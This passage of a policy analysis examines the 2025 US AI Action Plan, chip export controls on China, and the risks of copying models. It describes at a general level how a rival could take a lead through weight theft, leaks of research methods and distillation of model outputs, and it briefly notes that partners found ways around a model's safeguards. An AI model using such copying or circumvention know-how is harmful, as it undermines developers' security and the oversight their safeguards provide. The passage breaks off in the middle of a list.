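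An action's priority is better judged by what would change first if an agency carried it out as written than by the plan's stated aims, because the White House presents the whole plan as a way to win the race. An action preserves the lead if it would advance the frontier of American AI, keep American technology from rivals, or let the government find out what frontier models can do. It accelerates adoption if it would help people or organisations use AI sooner or better. Some actions would do both directly, and some would do neither.

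| Group | Actions | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-preservation | 17 | Export controls and technology protection, including work with allies (7); national security evaluations of American and foreign models (5); frontier research (2); security at AI companies (1); intelligence on foreign AI projects (1); keeping adversaries' technology out of data centres (1) |
| Adoption-acceleration | 28 | Use of AI by federal agencies, the armed forces and intelligence services (16); laboratories, research organisations and secure access to federal data (5); use by businesses (4); workers' AI skills (2); exports of American AI (1) |
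| Both | 37 | Data centres, electricity, chip factories and the workforce for them (18); deregulation (5); scientific datasets (4); computing power for researchers and start-ups (3); research on interpretability and control (3); methods of evaluating AI (3); standards for high-security data centres (1) |
| Neither | 21 | Cybersecurity, incident response and biosecurity (8); labour-market research and help for displaced workers (4); ideological content (3); deepfakes in the legal system (3); manufacturing, including robots and drones (2); diplomacy over international AI rules (1) |

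The plan's adoption and lead-preservation actions mostly fall under different pillars. The innovation pillar contains 24 of the 28 adoption actions, and the diplomacy and security pillar contains 12 of the 17 lead-preservation actions.

Several of these classifications could have been different. A data centre can train the next frontier model or run an existing one for a hospital, and the same building permit covers both uses. The 18 actions on data centres, power and chip factories therefore count as both lead-preservation and adoption. Someone who limited lead-preservation to controls, security and oversight, and counted adoption only once an organisation starts using a tool, would move all 18 to "neither", making it the largest group, with 39 actions.

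Interpretability research, which investigates how a model arrives at its outputs, is harder to place. The White House concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it wants better explanations for the sake of adoption, so that the armed forces can rely on AI where lives are at stake. Someone who expects an explosion would fund the same research to find out whether an AI system that designs its own successors is safe. The research therefore counts as both. Classifying it by the White House's reason alone would raise the adoption group from 28 to 31.

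Retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI counts as neither preserving the lead nor speeding up adoption, even though it is a form of training. Its first effect is to help those people find other work, and it does not help employers use AI.

Actions that promote adoption outnumber those that preserve the lead under all these variations. But the count gives every action equal weight, and a new control on chipmaking components could easily matter more than a staff exchange between agencies. The three executive orders that President Trump signed alongside the plan are another clue to its priorities. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, one required agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy and ideological neutrality, another sped up data centre construction, and the third set up a programme to export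 American AI. None dealt with chip controls or testing frontier models.

### What the plan leaves out

The plan places no binding safety duties on frontier labs. It does not require any company to submit a model for testing, report a dangerous capability or delay a release. Government evaluators would test models "in partnership with" developers, and security agencies would "collaborate" with them against theft. The plan is stricter about federally funded laboratories that order synthetic DNA, for which it calls for enforcing customer screening "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Its main condition for AI developers concerns ideological bias and applies only to those that want federal contracts.

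The plan lacks a forecast partly because of its purpose. CSET describes it as a set of mostly near-term proposals, limited to tools that federal agencies already have. The text never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It comes closest to admitting uncertainty in its section on jobs, where it recommends that a research hub in the Department of Labor prepare scenarios for "a range of potential AI impact levels". It recommends nothing equivalent for national security. The plan therefore sets no warning sign, such as a measured acceleration of AI research, for when officials should move from promoting frontier models to restraining them.

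### What its authors believed

Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, as the main staff drafter.

Their public statements lean towards the diffusion view. In 2025, Kratsios told a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers that the truly revolutionary part would be the uses people found for frontier models (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). Ball's view is less clear. He explained in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, why AI research may be unusually easy to automate, but that essay does not establish what he expected when he drafted the plan.

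Sacks was the most explicit. On 9 August 2025, less than three weeks after the plan came out, he declared on the social network X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". They had depended, he wrote, on a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole statement and endorses it. Sacks offered three observations as evidence that the opposite was happening:

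- the leading models had similar benchmark scores;
- companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought a rapid take-off would make impossible;
- models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, instead of one becoming best at everything.

He added that open models provided 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He also said that AI was still "at zero" in setting its own objectives, and that people had to supply the context and check the results. He called the situation "Goldilocks", with five American companies competing hard and none in control. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted that he acknowledged this could change.

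His observations about competition still hold in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied for first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Google's best had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By November, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken the top two places. Specialisation also persists, though the differences are small. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 points to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

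Open models look weaker than Sacks's percentages suggest. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open model is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. When Epoch tested models on its own office work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. The closed models did well on those tasks but fell short when they had to design experiments or interpret results, which partly supports Sacks's claim that people still have to direct the work.

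Sacks's conclusion has since weakened. He treated self-improvement and a runaway leader as a single prediction, so he counted evidence against a runaway leader as evidence against self-improvement too. METR now tentatively credits AI with most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, and Lorica notes that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Yet Anthropic has not pulled well ahead of OpenAI. Several labs can speed up together, in which case their scores stay close while all of them rise faster.

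Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes METR's findings as evidence that the company has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A one-off doubling of speed would not produce an intelligence explosion.

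Even in August 2025, close competition between AI companies was a poor test of the explosion view. *AI 2027* places the steep acceleration in 2027, so someone who held that view would have expected several companies to have similar models in 2025. Competition among five American companies is also weak evidence about the US lead over China, which export controls are meant to protect.

Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) reports that Sacks left the AI post in March 2026, after using the 130 days his temporary appointment allowed, and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Six months later Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the renaming as the start of an era. The 2025 plan never used the new term, so the renaming is weak evidence that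 the administration's forecast of AI progress has changed.

### What companies wanted, and what Biden had done

More than 10,000 people and organisations answered the administration's request for ideas in early 2025, and CSET finds many of their recommendations in the plan. In submissions published that March, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all asked for more electricity for data centres and faster adoption of AI by the government, which is also their customer.

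Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differed most over forecasts and controls. Anthropic expected AI to match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. It therefore argued for tighter chip controls, government testing of models for national security risks and better security at the labs. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. OpenAI wanted federal policy to shield companies from differing state laws, legal protection for training on copyrighted material, and an export strategy that would spread American AI abroad. Google shared OpenAI's concerns about state laws and copyright, and complained that the Biden administration's chip export rules put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies.

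| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | No | No | Late 2026 or early 2027 | No |
| Chip exports | Use them to spread American AI | Lighter burden on cloud companies | Tighter controls | Exports to allies, stricter enforcement against adversaries |
| State AI laws | Federal pre-emption | Federal pre-emption | Not a main request | Less federal money for states with burdensome laws |
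| Use by government | Faster | Faster | Faster | Faster |

The plan gave each company part of what it wanted. It includes Anthropic's requests on testing and chips but not the forecast that motivated them, so an official could support them for other reasons. OpenAI got an export programme, but neither OpenAI nor Google got a copyright provision or the outright pre-emption of state laws. These overlaps do not prove that the companies influenced the plan, because many other respondents asked for similar things.

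The plan differed most from the Biden administration's policy on oversight. Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Stanford HAI, a research institute that tracked the order, records that Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The plan did not replace these reporting requirements.

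In other areas, the plan kept more of Biden's approach. Biden's officials had restricted chip exports to China and set up the government's first institute for testing frontier models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a central role in the plan. Biden had also told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Both administrations therefore sought to preserve the US lead and speed up adoption, but Trump's plan put more weight on adoption and exports, and replaced compulsory reporting with cooperation.

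### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, audited all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify progress on the remaining 33 from public information, though some work on them may be secret.

The audit counted a recommendation as "completed" if an agency had produced the public document, programme or other administrative output it called for, which is a modest standard. It found the most progress where a department could complete a recommendation by issuing something, and the least where the department needed construction, money from Congress or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

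On adoption, agencies had new ways to buy AI tools and some grants for retraining, but there was little evidence that purchasing had improved or that workers had been trained. A national programme that lends computing power and other resources to researchers had supported more than 600 teams. The market in computing power meant to help start-ups did not exist.

Progress on infrastructure had mostly been in planning and permitting. The Department of Energy had chosen four federal sites for a first round of data centres, and two private projects had entered a faster permitting process. The audit found no completed data centre, no additional electricity and no shorter waiting times that it could credit to the plan. The export programme had received 78 applications, but the Department of Commerce had not named any winning packages.

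On preserving the lead, the administration had not made major changes to the Biden-era chip controls by August. CAISI had published evaluations of several Chinese models, though the public record does not show whether other agencies use them. Neither of the two new biosecurity mechanisms had appeared: enforced screening of DNA orders and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

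In June 2026 the administration also temporarily restricted non-Americans' access to Anthropic's newest system, a step not foreseen in the plan, after the company's partners reported ways around the system's safeguards. A voluntary framework for testing frontier models followed in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not made it public.

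Later that month the administration announced an accord with AI companies. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with the companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The labs are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, but the accord is not binding.

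## Export controls on AI chips

An export control bars companies from selling a product abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep the chips from China. In November 2026 it extended the controls to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, and by early December Congress was close to writing stricter limits into law. The controls appeal most to people who expect an intelligence explosion, but a shortage of chips also limits how widely a country can use AI.

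### From a licence to a working model

A chip control works through a series of steps, each of which takes time. When BIS refuses a licence, fewer chips reach the rival's data centres, so the rival owns less compute. Its labs then train smaller models or run fewer experiments, and its companies run fewer copies of the models they have.

In 2025, Erich Grunewald, who researches chip policy, estimated that a buyer needs 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips, and that a lab then needs another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. The total delay is one to two and a half years, which Grunewald rounds to one to two. Companies that only want to run an existing model feel the shortage sooner because they don't have to train one.

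Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to reduce the supply of chips than controls on the chips themselves, because they first have to limit what factories can make. The most important tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and China has been unable to buy one since 2019. Chinese factories instead use ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Grunewald expected tool controls that began in 2025 to reduce Chinese chip production by the late 2020s and to affect AI models around 2030.

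The dates below apply these estimates to a control that takes effect in December 2026. The first row assumes that data centres meet a 90-day deadline in the November rule on rented chips.

| Control on | Change in the rival's compute | Change in its new models |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips that are already running | From February 2027 | From the next training run |
| Buying AI chips | Second half of 2027 | End of 2027 to mid-2029 |
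| Buying chipmaking tools | Around 2030 | Around 2031 |

Loosening a control takes just as long to help the rival. Chips that China bought in early 2026 would mostly affect its models from 2027 onward.

Once an export control reduces a country's supply of AI chips, its position can worsen quickly because most of the world's AI computing capacity comes from new chips. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide 70% of the total, and a country that received no new chips would see its share of world capacity fall by 70% within a year. Growth may have slowed since. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

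### The rules since 2022

The October 2022 rules covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers in China and equipment for making advanced chips. A year later BIS (2023) tightened them, with the stated aim of keeping China from using critical technologies to modernise its armed forces. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further controls on chipmaking equipment.

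The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its last days, in January 2025. Despite its name, the rule has little to do with the diffusion view. It would have sorted every country into tiers with different licensing requirements for chips, and it put controls on the weights of some models. It limited chip sales to more than 150 countries, according to The Washington Post's *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, so for a year and a half exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

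In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation older than the company's Blackwell series. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions:

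- It may ship no more than half as many units of a chip to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale must not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited companies cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

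The government also takes 25% of the price. Chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can collect its share as an import fee. Brookings notes that some commentators consider this fee an illegal charge for a licence.

The volume cap still allows large sales to China. If exporters used all of it, China would receive one H200 for every two that American customers had bought, or a third of the combined total. However, American customers can also buy Blackwell chips, which exporters cannot sell to China.

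Before the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule, a small fraction of the number in a modern AI data centre. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

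The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass the chips on. It exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale.

Congress may soon go further. Lawmakers have been adding three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass*, describes their contents:

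- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it also covers remote access.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Department of Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators softened one part, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban.

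Senator Jim Banks got the first bill into the Senate's version of the defence act in July (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Beijing denounced all three bills that month as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, approved them on 3 December. The bills were not yet law on 5 December, but McGuire thought Congress would probably pass them by the end of the year (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

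An 18-month ban is long enough for the world's compute to become four to six times as large, if it keeps growing between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year.

### Do controls come too late?

In 2025 the researcher David Manheim argued that chip policy could not win an AI race under either view of AI progress. If takeoff, the point at which AI starts to improve itself rapidly, is near, the location of the chips is already settled because factories and power plants take too long to build. If AI develops gradually, models will spread everywhere long before faster growth gives one country a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips will go wherever they earn the most, and export controls act like a tax that raises chip prices and makes smuggling profitable. Manheim argued that governments should focus on adoption and deregulation because the gains go to whoever uses AI best.

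Peter Wildeford, who works on export control policy, replied that Manheim had treated a range of dates as a choice between two. Wildeford thought China much less likely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035 than after. In the years between, a compute advantage of two or three years might be decisive even without a sudden takeoff, since better AI helps engineers design better chips and data centres. A control also doesn't have to stop every chip to be useful. Russia still sells its oil under Western sanctions, but Wildeford noted that it had to accept $15–20 a barrel less than the world price.

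Manheim had also assumed that a Chinese company could rent the compute it could not buy. Grunewald gave several reasons why renting is a poor substitute. Large AI developers want their own clusters, which they can configure as they like and rely on keeping. Chinese privacy law makes it harder to process data abroad. Renting also leaves the customer dependent on the government of the country where the chips are, and the United States could cut off most of the world's rentable compute, as the November rule has since begun to do.

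These replies changed Manheim's mind about controls on chips, though not about policies to bring chip factories to the United States. The remaining objection was that many people who favour controls expect takeoff by about 2030, so a tool control that first affects models around then would come too late on their timeline.

That objection is stronger now. If AI fully automates AI research in 2027, as Kokotajlo thinks slightly more likely than not, the MATCH Act will have no effect in time, and a new ban on chip sales will have little. The remote-access rule could still matter, and so could the chips China has been unable to buy since 2022. Someone who expects takeoff next year should therefore care most about enforcing the existing rules. Tool controls help only if takeoff is at least five years away, although they look like a measure for people who fear it is imminent.

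Manheim's point about electricity is weaker. Cheap power helps a country that has chips, but electricity is too small a part of the cost for cheap power to make up for a lack of chips. Manheim calculated that chips a quarter as efficient would still be the better choice for running models wherever power cost less than a quarter as much. But a $30,000 chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, would use only about $1,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it lasted four years, it would lose $7,500 of its value each year.

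Export controls can serve goals other than winning. In another discussion, Wildeford argued that they give the United States leverage for a mutual pause, because China has little reason to agree to one if it is about to catch up. This fits Kokotajlo's Plan A, in which China signs an agreement because it is behind. Grunewald was less sure that keeping the controls would make a pause more likely, but thought they would give the United States some slack to use for safety if no agreement came. The controls don't require American labs to use it that way.

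### Why chips matter even if AI spreads slowly

Wildeford also made an argument that does not depend on takeoff. With ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own), even if the two countries' models were equally good. Better models would add to this advantage.

On the diffusion view, extra chips are useful only if people have work for them. Suppose two countries each have 100 million office workers and use the same model. Country A has enough chips to run 20 million agents at once, and country B has enough for 2 million. The number of agents at work in each country is the smaller of the number that workers want and the number that the chips can run.

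| Workers who want an agent | Agents at work in A | Agents at work in B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 1 million | None |
| 5% | 5 million | 2 million | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 10 million | 2 million | 5 to 1 |
| 20% | 20 million | 2 million | 10 to 1 |
| 40% | 20 million | 2 million | 10 to 1 |

B's shortage makes no difference until more than 2% of its workers want an agent. Once demand reaches 20%, A has ten times as many agents at work, although its model is no better. A chip control therefore becomes more valuable as adoption spreads. On the diffusion view, that takes years, and B can use the time to build its own chips, so the control has to last a long time to be worth much. A's extra chips also go unused if its own firms are slow to adopt AI. Controls and faster adoption are complements in this example, because A needs both to reach its full advantage.

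The threshold would fall if agents came to need more compute for each task, and rise if models needed less compute to run. Newer chips may also be better at running agents than their raw computing power suggests. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew only 2.6-fold. If most of the difference comes from the newest chips, which the controls keep from China, America's share of compute understates its advantage in running agents.

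### The dispute over the H200

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called the H200 decision "nuts" and said the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". In January 2026 he and Tal Feldman wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time. If it accelerates, they want controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, as tight as the government can enforce. The Brookings article, which defended the H200 sales in February, accepts this framework but argues that AI has levelled off.

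According to the article, adding more data and compute seemed to have "hit a wall", leading models had become hard to tell apart, and future progress would come from useful applications. It concluded that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers, with little effect on Chinese AI. It cited as evidence capable open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu had built entirely with Chinese chips.

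Officials can no longer justify the chip sales by claiming that AI progress has stalled. Since that claim was made, METR has found that progress at Anthropic is speeding up, and AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Neither development proves that superintelligence is imminent.

The argument that controls should be loosened if superintelligence is far off assumes that compute matters mainly for reaching superintelligence first. The example of the two countries shows why that assumption is wrong. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is decades away can still want to keep chips from a military rival, as Webster's marathoners might.

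Export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales to China, which leaves them less money for research, and give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. While chips are scarce, the lost revenue is small because Nvidia can sell the same chips to other buyers, but it would grow if the shortage ended. BIS evidently had scarcity in mind when it made the export licences conditional on sufficient supply at home.

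The second drawback depends on whether China would otherwise have bought American chips. The record since January suggests it would have bought only some. China approved some H200 imports but set its own limits to protect its drive for self-reliance, and by late February no chips had been delivered. Faisal reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter. Making China dependent on American chips requires Beijing's cooperation, which has been limited.

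Wrongly withholding chips is also easier to correct than wrongly selling them. If the United States withholds chips and superintelligence turns out to be distant, it can sell them later, though customers may have switched to Huawei by then. It cannot recover chips it has already sold if takeoff comes.

### What the controls have achieved

Compute shares are the clearest evidence. Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026, against roughly 10% for China, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. This ratio of nearly eight to one is not far from Wildeford's ten to one. Epoch relied mainly on customs records, because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

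China has about 18% of AI chips by number but a smaller share of computing power, because its average chip is roughly half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. If China had the same number of chips but they were as good as everyone else's, the American advantage would be about four to one instead of nearly eight to one. Epoch attributes the weaker chips partly to the controls. Beijing also encourages companies to buy Chinese chips, and American companies have far more money to spend. Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so the full advantage of nearly eight to one is only an upper limit on what the controls have contributed.

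Customs records probably also miss chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent, since these are recorded as exports to other countries. If such chips increased China's share by half, the American advantage would fall from nearly eight to one to about five to one.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that McGuire describes as a Chinese shell company. Citing *The New York Times*, McGuire says a newly registered Singaporean firm took ownership of Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after the United States banned chip sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and had never run a data centre. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. With a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in loans and other financing, it then bought billions of dollars'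 worth of AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of its main suppliers had been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the US government's trade blacklist. Companies can sell chips to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

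Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, but did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. Without that number, nobody outside the company and the investigation can tell whether smuggled chips provide a small or large share of China's compute.

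The Chip Security Act would make smuggling easier to detect. Nvidia has already announced that cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can track its chips for government audits. The remote-access rule covers a separate problem, since location tracking would not have exposed a customer in Beijing who rented chips that never left Malaysia. But the rule works only if someone finds out who really owns the customer, and Megaspeed passed as Singaporean for years.

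America's lead over China is much smaller in models than in compute. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, an advantage of nearly eight to one corresponds to about 21 months, but Mallaby estimates that Chinese labs are only eight months behind. They narrow the gap by building on published research, using chips more efficiently, renting compute abroad and training on the outputs of American models. Critics see the small gap between models as a sign that the controls have failed. But the controls may do more to limit China's use of AI than the quality of its models, because labs can imitate a model more easily than they can run millions of copies of it.

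The remote-access rule may also widen the gap in models. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a major model every six months but could release only one a year without rented chips. A lab's latest model is on average half a release interval old, so the average age of this lab's latest model would rise from about three months to six, even if each release were as good as before. In the earlier illustration, three extra months of lead matter little at one doubling a year but a great deal at ten.

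### China's own chips

Export controls would lose most of their effect if China could make enough good chips itself. It has made progress on chip quality. In 2025, Wildeford pointed out that DeepSeek had spent the year trying and failing to train a model on Huawei's chips. Within months, Zhipu had trained GLM-5 on them.

Quantity is a harder problem. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. They expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but think the controls will keep it from catching up. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's would have to grow 5.6-fold a year to match it in four years. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger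 in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The main obstacle is lithography. Grunewald expects China to lack extreme ultraviolet machines for at least another five years, and perhaps well into the 2030s. He reports that SMEE, a Chinese toolmaker that has worked on lithography for more than two decades, had almost no market share in 2025 and had yet to produce even the type of deep ultraviolet machine that Chinese factories import. McGuire reports that the MATCH Act, which targets this dependence on imports, would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced deep ultraviolet type.

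Manheim expects Chinese investment to overcome these barriers eventually, since Beijing can subsidise an industry for longer than most private investors would wait, and an embargo gives it more reason to. Wildeford agrees that China could catch up significantly after 2035. If they are right, the controls would delay China by about a decade. That would be more than enough time on the explosion view. On the diffusion view, the delay might end just as AI came into general use, and by then Chinese industry would no longer need anything the United States could withhold. The MATCH Act also has costs for allies, as ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Without Dutch and Japanese cooperation, the United States would have to force its rules on companies it does not regulate at home.

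### Selling American AI to other countries

The Action Plan pairs the controls on China with a drive to export the American "full stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to friendly countries. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose complete packages, and the government helps promote and finance the ones it selects. The Wilson Center's audit found that the Department of Commerce had not named any winning packages by late August 2026, so there were no results to assess.

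Supporters of AI exports want other countries to build their AI on American products, as many already build on American cloud services and operating systems. Customers then fit their data, staff and procedures to the American system, which makes switching expensive. This argument relies on the diffusion view, because such dependence takes years to form and would matter little if one lab were about to build superintelligence. David Sacks took the argument further. According to The Washington Post, he and his colleagues favoured selling as many chips as possible, even to China.

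The argument for selling AI chips is reasonable for third countries, but officials often overstate its urgency by warning that China will sell if the United States does not. Huawei makes a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia and cannot meet China's own needs, let alone those of the Gulf states or Southeast Asia. For the next few years, the United States can therefore attach conditions to its chip exports without losing many customers to Huawei. The warning is more convincing for models, since anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on whatever chips are available.

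The harder problem is that the best customers for the American AI stack are often the most likely smuggling routes. BIS added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to its licensing rules because of diversion, but an export programme needs fast-growing markets like these. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) promised in one sentence both to promote American technology worldwide and to keep sensitive technology from misuse.

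The exemption for American buyers points to a way of doing both. An American cloud company can still build a data centre in Malaysia and sell AI services to Malaysian firms. The customers get the models, but the chips stay under the control of a company that US officials can inspect and order to cut off a customer. That power is also the main drawback for foreign customers. A government that wants AI it can rely on in a dispute with Washington will prefer to own the chips, and some will accept slower Chinese ones to do so once Huawei has enough to sell.

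## Protecting models and data centres from theft and copying

Export controls make it harder for China to build its own frontier models, but they don't stop it from copying American ones. A rival can steal a finished model's weights, learn a lab's methods from its staff, train on the answers a model gives to paying users, or download weights that a lab has published. These four methods of copying matter most to people who expect an intelligence explosion.

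### How a lead leaks

A rival gains the most from a single theft by stealing a model's weights, which contain the result of all the compute, data and research that went into the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from them. The compute cost less than half a cent for about 750 words in 2024. The thief also escapes the safeguards and monitoring that the lab applies to its customers. Labs can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on a few closely guarded systems.

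A lab's methods can be worth more in the long run, because a rival can use them in every model it trains from then on. They are also harder to protect, because they exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). Some of the most important are short enough to pass on in a conversation. The experts consulted for the paper rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the best intelligence services. Some leaks happen without a spy, when an employee talks too freely at a conference. The main defence is to divide up the work so that few people know a whole method.

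Through distillation, a developer can imitate a stronger model without breaking in to steal it. The developer sends the model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an early example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. Such a copy falls short of the original, and making it still takes compute. Labs can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and revealing less of how a model reasons, but they can't fully prevent it while they sell access.

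When a lab publishes a model's weights, rivals get everything they could have got by stealing them, and the lab cannot take the weights back, so the only way to protect them is not to publish them.

### A twelve-month lead after a leak

Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January, and a Chinese lab would need until the following January to match it unaided. The table applies the earlier formula to this twelve-month lead, with these assumptions about each leak:

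- **Weights:** a thief copies them one month after the model is finished.
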